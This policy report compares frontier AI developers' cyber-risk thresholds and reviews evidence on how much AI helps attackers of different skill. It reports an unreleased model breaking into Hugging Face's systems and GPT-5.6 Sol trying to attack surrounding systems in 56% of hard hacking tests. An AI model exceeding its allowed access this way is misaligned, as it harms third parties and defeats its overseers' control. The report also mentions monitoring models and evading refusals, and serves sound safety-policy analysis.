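The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, which includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The lower threshold probably brings weaker attackers into scope, since a criminal gang could more plausibly cause $1 billion in losses than $200 billion.

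The Frontier Governance Framework also serves as OpenAI's public summary of its safety rules under the EU code. Its definition of cyber risk for this purpose includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact of attacks. Lower barriers matter most to beginners, but attackers at any tier could cause greater impact, so the definition covers every tier without singling one out.

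### The first Critical rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for a model called Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, and it released the model two days later.

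OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the rating, including one in which Astra had to break into a widely used browser and another in which it had to break into the core of an operating system. Human experts set the goal and watched for safety problems, but they were not allowed to contribute knowledge or ideas. Astra found several unknown flaws in the browser and had a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

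The security company Irregular separately tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical rating therefore depends on how one interprets "many" and "hardened". OpenAI treats test results as a lower limit on what a model can do, which is a fair reason to choose the higher rating in a doubtful case.

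The experts did not share their knowledge with Astra, so the tests are good evidence about whether amateurs could obtain exploits. If Astra needs only a goal, a beginner with unrestricted access could presumably get the same exploit. The beginner would still have to choose a victim, deliver the exploit and avoid being caught. On Irregular's shorter challenges, Astra averaged 100% success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but 52% at evading defences.

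The tests are less informative about how much a state team would gain. OpenAI notes that human researchers normally direct such an agent, pointing it at parts of the software they know well and stopping it from following dead ends. A skilled team that did this would probably achieve more with Astra than the tests recorded. Irregular did give one figure relevant to throughput, estimating that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

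The framework's rule for Critical was to halt further development. OpenAI paused only the activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, so it applied the rule to individual activities rather than to the whole model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports a two-week pause in some training after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

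The resulting safeguards address two kinds of attacker, malicious users and the model itself. OpenAI limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered high-risk. It therefore sorts users by how suspicious they look, whatever their skill. To guard against the model, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions. It also tested whether models would attack surrounding systems when given a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

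Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. The changes OpenAI announced concern safeguards during training and deployment, and OpenAI did not mention naming attackers.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the developers' cyber thresholds in January 2026. It quotes Google DeepMind's threshold from version 3.0 of its framework, which a model crosses if it gives "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold names no attacker, phase or baseline.

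Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so in principle Google's threshold can cover every tier at once. Suppose one model enables 1,000 amateurs to cause an extra $1 million each in expected damage, while another enables one state to cause an extra $1 billion. Both models add $1 billion in expected damage, but they need quite different safeguards. Readers can't tell which case applies unless Google publishes the calculation.

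Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* outlines this kind of reasoning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's analysts looked for scenarios in which the model could help an attacker, then estimated the additional harm. They call the estimates highly uncertain because historical data is so scarce. Hacking has a much longer record of incidents, but catastrophic ones are also rare.

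Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* places cyber risks under misuse and covers misaligned models in a separate section, so its cyber threshold, unlike OpenAI's, seems to assume a human attacker. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026, when the company updated an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) to introduce "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but still below the critical level.

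The update also raised the security standard for models that pose misuse risks. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new standard as RAND's Security Level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. RAND puts both kinds of attacker in OC3. Google is thus fairly specific about who might steal a model, but it does not specify in its critical cyber threshold who might misuse one.

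Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, reached an early-warning "alert threshold" for hacking but not the critical level, according to Google's text in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. This result can't be compared directly with Astra's rating, because Google's threshold depends on expected harm and OpenAI's depends on what the model can do unaided.

For Anthropic, Jackson and colleagues quote an older version (2.2) of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes a model that can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" and again names no attacker. A model could automate an attack for anyone, but it can only enhance the work of somebody who can already attack, so the two verbs suit different tiers. The word "destructive" might exclude espionage, although one of the policy's examples is an extensive network intrusion that is hard to detect.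 Jackson and colleagues list no risk level for this threshold. They note that Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework has tiers of cyber risk and treats novelty, persistence and the extent of automation as important. These criteria describe the attack more than the attacker.

### The companies that name a person

Amazon, Microsoft and the AI company Magic are more specific. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor", such as somebody with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking. A model meets the threshold if it helps this person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond what public research and tools offer.

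Microsoft has four levels. At the Low level, a model can only provide information. At Medium, it helps a low-skilled attacker with simple phishing and similar work. At High, it helps a low- to medium-skilled attacker carry out highly disruptive attacks. A model reaches Critical if it helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities or enables a "well-resourced and expert actor" to use novel strategies against hardened targets.

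Magic also includes two attackers. One is an expert whose costs for finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure fall at least tenfold. The other is as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, has three months and $1 million worth of computing power, and gains a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. This second attacker does not fit well on RAND's scale, having the budget and time of an OC3 operation but working alone instead of in a team of ten. The profile is still realistic, because AI agents running on that computing power can replace the other nine people.

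Meta's thresholds describe outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a company network that follows best security practice. Unusually, Meta compares the model with criminal services. The automated attack has to cost significantly less than the same service on the black market, or take only a short time. Meta's thresholds reflect better than the others that attackers can buy a phase of an attack they can't complete themselves.

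The table classifies the thresholds by the wording given by Jackson and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI. The third column is an interpretation, because the companies mostly don't use the terms "capability uplift" and "throughput uplift" in their thresholds.

| Document and threshold | Attacker named | Uplift | Phases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, High | None | Mostly throughput | Finding and exploiting flaws, or a whole attack |
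| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, Critical | None, since the model works without a human | Capability | Finding and exploiting flaws, or a whole attack |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, Tier 2 | Small organisations | Both | The same, with staying hidden among the examples |
| Google DeepMind framework 3.0, cyber uplift level 1 | None | Either | None specified |
| Anthropic policy 2.2 | None | Either | Exploits, malware and hidden intrusions |
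| Amazon, Critical | Moderately skilled person | Capability | Finding and exploiting flaws |
| Microsoft, Medium | Low-skilled attacker | Mostly throughput | Choosing targets, planning and phishing |
| Microsoft, High | Low- to medium-skilled attacker | Capability | Exploits and malware, up to destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled attacker, or well-resourced expert | Capability | Finding and exploiting flaws, or new strategies |
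| Magic, Critical | Expert, and talented student with $1 million in computing power | Throughput for the expert, capability for the student | Finding zero-days, or breaking infrastructure |
| Meta, three outcomes | None | Either | A whole attack, zero-days or large-scale fraud |

Most rows include finding and exploiting flaws. Most of this work belongs to weaponization, the most expensive phase in Google DeepMind's cost survey. Reconnaissance was the second most expensive, but only Microsoft's Medium level clearly refers to it separately from a whole attack. Thresholds for end-to-end attacks cover all seven phases, so a model that does only six doesn't meet them. A model that only studied targets and sorted stolen files for an intelligence service would probably cross none of the upper thresholds, except perhaps Google's, even if it saved the service months of work.

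No threshold in the table names a state or an insider, and none covers tampering with products, which defines the Defense Science Board's Tier V. The experts described in Microsoft's and Magic's thresholds come closest to a state team. A ransomware affiliate is also hard to place, because it may have little skill of its own but rent very good tools.

### The consensus and the reasons for it

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include six of these companies, sees an emerging consensus on two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. It crosses the second if it can carry out whole attacks without human intervention.

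The wording of the thresholds only weakly supports the first part of this consensus. Of the six companies the Forum lists, only Amazon and Microsoft mention a person's level of skill. The Forum based its account on discussions among experts from its member companies, so it may know more about the companies' intentions than the published thresholds show. It also reports that several of the companies use threat models, which describe who might attack, how and with what resources. A company may have considered several tiers of attacker and then left them out of the final wording.

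The Forum says help for beginners matters because it reduces the expertise, money or time an attack requires. It says full automation matters because human attackers have limited skill and hours, whereas an autonomous system could work on many targets without stopping.

The Forum admits that the frameworks generally have no threshold for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these may be able to do the most harm. It suggests the omission could be justified because such attackers may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms, but it offers no evidence for either reason. It also leaves open how to compare a small amount of help for many beginners with a large amount of help for a single attacker.

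### Grading the task or the attacker

The UK's AI Security Institute grades tasks by the human skill they require, so it can assign grades without deciding who will use the model.

A model that solves all the practitioner tasks but none of the expert ones, and needs little guidance, would let an apprentice do work they couldn't do before. It would only save time for practitioners and experts, though perhaps a lot of time for experts if they spend most of their week on practitioner-level work.

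A task's grade therefore indicates whose skills the model can replace, and only attackers below that grade can gain a new ability from a model that solves the task. But years of experience measure only skill, while RAND's levels also depend on staff, money, time, infrastructure and access. A beginner who can now solve expert tasks has not directly acquired any of these. To learn how much a particular attacker gains, an evaluator has to give the model to people like that attacker, as human uplift studies do, or estimate the gain.

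Thresholds that describe how hard the work is are easily confused with thresholds that describe how skilled the attacker is. Jackson and colleagues list Meta and Google DeepMind among the companies whose thresholds refer to highly skilled attackers. Google's quoted wording doesn't mention an attacker at all. Meta's mentions experts only to show how difficult the model's task is, which is to solve practice challenges at a professional level or find flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month. The person using the model could be a complete beginner. The list also omits Magic, whose threshold does name an expert attacker.

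### Are words like "novice" too vague to test?

Jackson and colleagues find five shortcomings in the thresholds:

- They concentrate on new and extreme abilities.
- They treat risk as a yes-or-no matter and give no probabilities.
- They use vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant".
- They don't define clear baselines.
- They often fail to specify whether a rating applies to the model alone or to the model in the hands of a certain kind of user.

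The first criticism is now partly out of date. In January 2026 the paper described as a low-probability threat a model that could take over a fully patched, well-defended network. By September, Astra had broken into a current browser and solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once. The rest of the criticism still holds, because a threshold for extreme abilities can miss a gradual improvement in ordinary attacks.

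Jackson and colleagues criticize most frameworks for comparing a new model with existing AI. If each model made attackers 10% more productive than the one before, five models would make them about 61% more productive (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), yet none would exceed a limit of 20% per model. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, avoids this problem. OpenAI uses fixed baselines in its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI self-improvement, but not in its cyber thresholds.

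The last criticism matters most for attacker tiers. Jackson and colleagues ask whether a model that "can automate attacks on hardened targets" can do so for a novice or only for an expert. They warn that companies that test models without experts may underestimate the risk, because experts could get more out of the models.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts much of the criticism about vagueness. It acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about what counts as "significant" uplift, that this makes companies hard to compare, and that an agreed definition would help.

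"Novice" is easier to defend because a company can define it. OpenAI did so for biology, and Amazon similarly defines a moderately skilled attacker by reference to an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. A tester can recruit people who fit either description. A company can also leave the user out of the threshold, as OpenAI does at Critical, and test the model alone. That removes one vague word but leaves others open to dispute, such as "many" and "hardened".

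Another response to the uncertainty is to err on the side of caution. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This makes the exact boundary less important, but it also restricts some models that are probably safe.

Numerical thresholds would be clearer still. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from the AI evaluator METR, shows what a complete framework could look like for an imaginary developer. Jackson and colleagues report that METR has also proposed cyber risk tiers, with example thresholds based on benchmark scores and the reliability of attacks. They themselves propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, which evaluators could use to combine test scores with expert estimates and update the result as evidence arrives.

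In a 2023 draft of its framework, OpenAI suggested rating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key hacking tasks, which would have directly measured throughput uplift for skilled attackers. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. Magic's tenfold reduction in cost is the nearest remaining equivalent, but Magic's threshold for its talented student requires only "a substantial chance" of success, which could mean 10% or 60%.

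## Which tier gains most from AI in tests and risk models?

A company that wants to specify a type of attacker in its threshold needs to know which attackers a model helps most. RAND's human uplift study, the randomised trial with 157 people, is the most direct attempt to find out. AISI commissioned it to learn about attackers below the level of expert hackers, so it leaves out the specialists a state would employ.

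### RAND's trial with chatbots

Aguirre and colleagues compared novices with technical participants, some of whom had a background in security. The three chains of challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. People in the AI group used leading chatbots of August 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had eight hours for the harder challenges, but almost all of them failed.

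On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. These gains are absolute, so if 20% of novices had finished without AI, for example, 38% would have finished with it. A relative gain of 18% would have raised the rate only to 23.6%.

The groups were too small for either figure to settle which gains more. Suppose half of the 157 participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and roughly half of them finished the chain. The margin of error on the difference between those two groups of novices would then be about 22 percentage points, more than the 18 that RAND observed. The comparison between tiers is even less certain. Novices gained 13 points more than technical participants, but the margin of error on that figure would be about 31 points, and RAND would have needed nearly six times as many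 people to reduce it to 13. The trial is therefore weak evidence that novices gain more, as Aguirre and colleagues say, and weak evidence against a large gain for either group.

The speed results also suggest that novices gain more from AI, and they are equally uncertain. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants who did so were 1.4 times faster. These figures exclude participants who failed. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the true gain would be larger than measured.

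AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. If that also happens outside the laboratory, chatbots may mainly increase the number of people who try an attack, rather than improve the attacks of those already trying.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* reports a similar effect from a smaller experiment. "Script kiddie" is hackers' slang for roughly what the Defense Science Board calls a Tier I attacker. In 101 attempts at eight simple hacking tasks, 38 novices got nearly one step further on average when they had code written by AI. The experiment included only novices, so it can't show whether more skilled people would have gained more.

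Refusals also affected RAND's results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more further messages to get help, which slowed them down. An attacker using a model retrained to stop refusing would not have this problem, so the trial may understate how much the models of 2025 could have helped such a person. It is hard to say how much this matters at each tier. A technical user may need less help with the step that the model refuses to explain, but may also ask more specific and suspicious questions.

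### The retest with an agent

Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, including those that almost no one in the trial had solved. During the attacks, the researchers intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

A chatbot explains what to do and can write code, but in the trial the participants had to run the code, understand the error messages and decide what to try next. An agent does all of this itself. That removes a problem Hamin and Scott noticed in 2023, when ChatGPT made mistakes that beginners couldn't recognise. However, the agents also used newer models, and RAND did not test the old models as agents or the new ones as chatbots, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from each change.

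Sperisen and colleagues conclude that attackers who previously needed somebody else's code to exploit even a known flaw can now have an agent write the code. On the Defense Science Board's scale, a Tier I attacker with such an agent can do the technical work of a Tier II attacker. The remaining obstacle is installing Claude Code, which some people would find daunting, but a chatbot can help them do it.

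If anyone who uses the agent gets the agent's result, every group's completion rate rises to about 100%, and each group gains the difference between that and its earlier rate. On the harder chains, novices and technical participants both started near zero, so both gain almost 100 percentage points. On the easiest chain, novices presumably did worse before, so they gain more. At least on these tasks, the agent removes the advantage that technical participants had over novices.

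That calculation depends on an assumption that RAND did not test. The retest had no participants or control group, and the agent's operators were researchers who had designed a study around these challenges. They may have been better than novices at noticing that a process had stopped or knowing when the agent had finished. A new trial with novices using agents would settle this fairly cheaply.

The challenges also had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests will need people or systems that detect attacks and respond, although such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are. A skilled attacker's advantage may lie partly in dealing with defenders. If so, a test without them makes the tiers look more alike than they are. Defenders can also use AI, which a test of attackers alone doesn't measure.

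The researchers also saw one model use progress that another model had made earlier on the same system, which saved it time and money. Outside a test, an amateur's agent might benefit in the same way from a more capable attacker's earlier break-in if the network's owner had not fully cleaned up. An investigator would then find traces of both attackers and might credit the amateur with the other's skill.

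### A competition in which experienced teams gained more

Results from the NeuroGrid hacking competition suggest the opposite. Hack The Box, which runs a platform for hacking challenges, compared teams that used AI agents with teams that did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams became considerably more productive with agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results.

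The event was much larger than RAND's trial. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the analysis covers 958 human teams and 120 teams with agents. The teams had 72 hours to work on 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty, and those with agents completed significantly more overall. People supervised the agents, so the competition tested a combination of human and machine that RAND's retest did not.

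Teams chose whether to compete with AI agents or as humans only, and a large sample does not make up for this lack of random assignment. The teams that chose agents may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their scores. An experienced team may have spent months setting up its agent, while an inexperienced one may have been trying an agent for the first time. The results could then reflect practice with agents as much as skill at hacking. The 120 teams were also spread over several skill levels, so some of the groups must have been small.

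Even so, the result is plausible, and it can be reconciled with RAND's. If an agent can complete a task alone, its user's skill adds little, so the weakest users gain most. If the task is slightly too hard for the agent, a skilled user can supply the missing idea or stop it from wasting time, while a novice still fails. Which group gains more would then depend on how hard the task is compared with what the agent can do alone. As agents improve, novices gain most on more tasks, but skilled attackers can move on to harder ones.

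### Nine risk models from OC1 to OC5

Experiments with volunteers can't easily include a state's intelligence service. Murray and colleagues, a team led by the research organisation SaferAI, used estimates instead. They built nine risk models, each describing one kind of attack by an attacker at one of RAND's levels. They treat an OC3 attacker, for instance, as able to carry out operations only up to OC3.

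Every model multiplies the team's four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. Suppose ten gangs each attack five companies a year, succeed 20% of the time and do $100,000 of damage with each success. The expected damage is 10 × 5 × 0.2 × $100,000, or $1 million a year. If AI doubles the number of gangs and raises their chance of success to 30%, the expected damage triples to $3 million.

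Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by breaking it into MITRE ATT&CK tactics and assuming that the attacker must succeed at each one they include. They multiply together the probability of success at each tactic, given that the previous one worked. This simplifies real attacks, in which partial success may be enough, but it makes the estimates manageable.

They then link each factor to a model's score on either Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. Estimators are told the hardest task that a hypothetical model can solve, and they judge how that model would change the factor. Murray and colleagues considered the best ability available in October 2025, when leading models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and a model that could solve everything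 in both. They assume that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities, whatever safeguards its developer has added.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The estimates for one model, in which an OC3 group attacks a small company with ransomware, came from a Delphi study. Experts in such a study make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so a full set was 50 estimates. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them.

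The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. One reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined model became more capable. The experts furthest from the group's average did not always give the widest ranges, which suggests that some were overconfident.

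Repeating this for nine risk models would have taken thousands of estimates. Murray and colleagues therefore used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked all its uplift estimates for implausible values. On the ransomware model, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

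Only the simulated experts covered all nine risk models. The human estimates concern a single OC3 attack, so they can't show whether OC3 gains more than OC1 or OC5. The simulated experts' caution would affect the ranking only if it differed between levels. It may have, because they were most cautious about quantities and so may have understated the gain most at levels where AI helps mainly by increasing the number of attackers.

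### Results by level

The table gives the estimated effect of the best AI available in October 2025, relative to attackers who use little or no AI.

| Level | Attack | Expected yearly damage | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Rises most | Rises |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Rises | Does not rise |
| OC2 | Breaking into networks to sell the access | Rises | Rises |
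| OC3 | Denial of service | Rises | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Rises | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Falls | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Rises | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Rises | Rises |
| OC5 | Espionage | Falls | Does not rise |

The lowest level gains most and the highest appears to lose, but the levels in between follow no clear order. Murray and colleagues conclude that AI does not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

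The apparent loss at OC5 is probably not real. The simulated experts did argue that the AI of the time could mislead a top-level team or get in its way, although they added that such a team would know how to limit the problem. But part of the fall comes from how they expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues calculate the average of a quantity from its lowest plausible value *a*, its most likely value *m* and its highest plausible value *b*:

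mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose the estimate of damage without AI has a most likely value of $10 million and a range of $1 million to $100 million. The mean is $23.5 million, because the high end pulls it up. A simulated expert who thinks AI changes nothing again gives $10 million as the most likely value, but with a range of only $5 million to $15 million. The mean falls to $10 million, so AI appears to more than halve the damage, although the expert has only given a narrower range. Murray and colleagues found this pattern in the OC5 model and in the model of ransomware against large companies.

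The large gain estimated at OC1 is also weakly supported, because it comes mostly from AI's ability to collect information about people and write personalized emails to them, which neither benchmark measures. The estimators had to guess how well a model would deceive people from how well it broke into software.

### More attackers or busier ones

Murray and colleagues also report how AI changes the number of attacks, which they call volume uplift:

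volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × attackers with AI) / (attempts per attacker without AI × attackers without AI)

The estimates were highest for OC1 phishing and OC2 data theft, but the formula does not distinguish between more attempts per attacker and more attackers. If 100 attackers made ten attempts each, volume uplift is 1.8 whether they now make 18 each or 80 newcomers join them and everyone makes ten. The first change is throughput uplift, while the second is closer to capability uplift if the newcomers had been unable to attack before.

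When the factors are considered separately, the number of attempts per attacker was never the factor that changed most. The simulated experts reasoned that criminals who attack more often are more likely to be caught, and that criminals lack the infrastructure for many more attacks. This is a little surprising, since a tool that saves labour could let existing attackers attack more often. The result agrees with RAND's suggestion that AI helps people to get started, although a simulated expert's reasoning is not independent evidence of how criminals behave.

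Two pairs of risk models were designed to test whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger targets. OC3 ransomware groups showed little sign of this, since the estimated number attacking small companies rose while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. In the OC4 models, more attackers turned to large infrastructure sites, especially once AI could solve every benchmark task, but successful attacks increased less there than at small sites. The simulated experts thought 2025 AI could not yet help much with the sophisticated exploits needed against large sites, but that an AI model able to solve both benchmarks probably could.

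By late 2026, the estimates for that more capable model are probably more relevant. By then, OpenAI's Astra could break into a current browser, which is harder than many of the benchmark tasks. For most of the nine attacks, the estimated damage with such a model is significantly higher than with the AI of 2025, but it still doesn't rise or fall steadily from OC1 to OC5.

Two design choices make the models less useful for comparing tiers. Each tier has its own kinds of attack, so nobody can separate the effect of being an OC1 attacker from the effect of phishing. An OC4 team that used AI for phishing might gain a lot as well. Murray and colleagues also left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as an amateur attacking critical infrastructure. That was reasonable for estimating damage in 2025, but it excludes what may be the most worrying form of uplift, in which AI makes an unrealistic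 attack realistic.

### AISI's ranges

AISI's simulated networks involve no human attacker, so they show roughly what somebody with no skill could get from a model.

On the first two ranges, AISI found that each tenfold increase in the computing power agents used during the attack added about the same amount of progress, and that performance did not level off. An attacker with $100,000 to spend on an attack would therefore get further with the same model than one with $1,000. This favours the higher tiers, even when the model does all the technical work.

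Results could also change without a new release. The version of Mythos Preview that completed both ranges was newer than the one AISI had tested before. AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated company network in three of ten attempts, half as many as Mythos Preview.

AISI then built harder ranges, and OpenAI's models have now solved the hardest, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all eleven that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model that succeeded only 75% of the time would have about a 3% chance of twelve successes in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable under these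 conditions.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network that the security company SpecterOps helped to build. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. The models were told only to gain administrator control of the research section. They worked out new techniques by forming hypotheses and running experiments, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

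GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had expected the range to hold out much longer.

### What tier does Zero Energy stand for?

AISI does not appear to have matched Zero Energy to any tier of human attacker. It had an estimate that its first company network would take an expert twenty hours. It considers Zero Energy significantly harder but, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), can't say precisely by how much. Thesis9 also points out that AISI needed five months to build the range. Some news reports contrasted those five months of human work with the model's fastest time, a little over five hours, although the figure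 doesn't measure how long a human team needed to break in.

On RAND's scale, a median run's cost and duration put it well within OC1, whose $1,000 budget would pay for five such runs. But what the model achieved looks more like the work of experienced professionals at OC3, since the model had to devise new attacks on a network that follows many good security practices.

The comparison with OC3 favors the model in several ways. A mistake in the setup let it reach internal systems without first breaking into them, so the test largely skipped getting into the network from outside. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation. No security team was watching, and the network was smaller than most real ones. On the other hand, no human steered the agent, and AISI thinks one could improve the results. An OC4 team with the same model might therefore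 do considerably better than the test suggests, but AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

With runs this cheap and reliable, money matters less than it did on the earlier ranges, and access to the model may matter more. AISI tested both models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and OpenAI offers the less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users. For now, an amateur would have to get around these restrictions, and a more skilled attacker may be better able to do so.

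This protection is probably temporary. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reviewed the design of Zero Energy, discusses the result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the centre expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027. The centre also thinks the newest models could possibly, perhaps probably, break into some British company networks already, especially those without basic protections. It adds that the victims could probably detect such attacks, which would hinder spies more than criminals in a hurry.

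### Why the studies disagree

The two studies cover mostly different people. RAND's participants ranged from novices to people with some technical training, while NeuroGrid also attracted experienced teams. The results conflict only if uplift must rise or fall steadily with skill, and there is no particular reason it should. Novices could gain more than technical amateurs, as RAND's trial weakly suggests, and elite teams could gain more than either. An amateur may gain because the agent does everything, and an elite team because it knows how to direct several agents at once.

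The AI models changed just as much. Between RAND's trial and the Zero Energy test, the standard form of AI assistance went from a chatbot that required a competent user to an agent that could work from a goal alone. The simulated experts in the risk models were still judging the AI of 2025 when they concluded that it might slow down a top-level espionage team.

Each test also covers only some phases of an attack. Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test the ability to find and exploit flaws, which is where an amateur is most likely to get stuck. They leave out much of the work where a state with its own stock of exploits could save time. A model that helped equally with every phase would therefore look most useful to amateurs in these tests.

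The same data can give different answers depending on whether gains are measured as ratios or differences. Suppose AI raises the number of challenges that a novice team solves from 1 to 4, and the number that an elite team solves from 10 to 30. The novices gain more as a ratio, since their output quadruples while the elite team's triples, but the elite team gains more as a difference, with 20 extra challenges solved against the novices' 3. RAND reports gains in completion as differences and gains in speed as ratios. Murray and colleagues use ratios throughout, which tend to make a gain look large when the starting point was low. Neither measure captures harm, which also depends on what each attacker would do with the extra ability.

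The evidence is thinnest for the strongest attackers. No OC4 or OC5 team took part in any of these experiments, and the only estimates of how much AI would help such a team come from a language model playing the part of an expert. Some states may have run trials with their own hackers, but they would have little reason to publish the results.

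## Which attackers have gained from AI in real attacks?

Some state hackers are caught using commercial AI models, so reports from the companies that run the models cover attackers whom no trial has included. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to analyse.

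### How Anthropic classified 832 accounts

The researchers summarized what each account had done, identified the attack methods and matched them to entries in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics in the version then in use. The median account used AI for 16 different techniques.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any method | 84.4% |
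| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare attacks, which fits Google DeepMind's finding that weaponization is usually the phase that takes the most resources. The figure for moving through a network may be low partly because Anthropic closed some accounts while attackers were still writing malware, before they could use Claude inside a victim's network.

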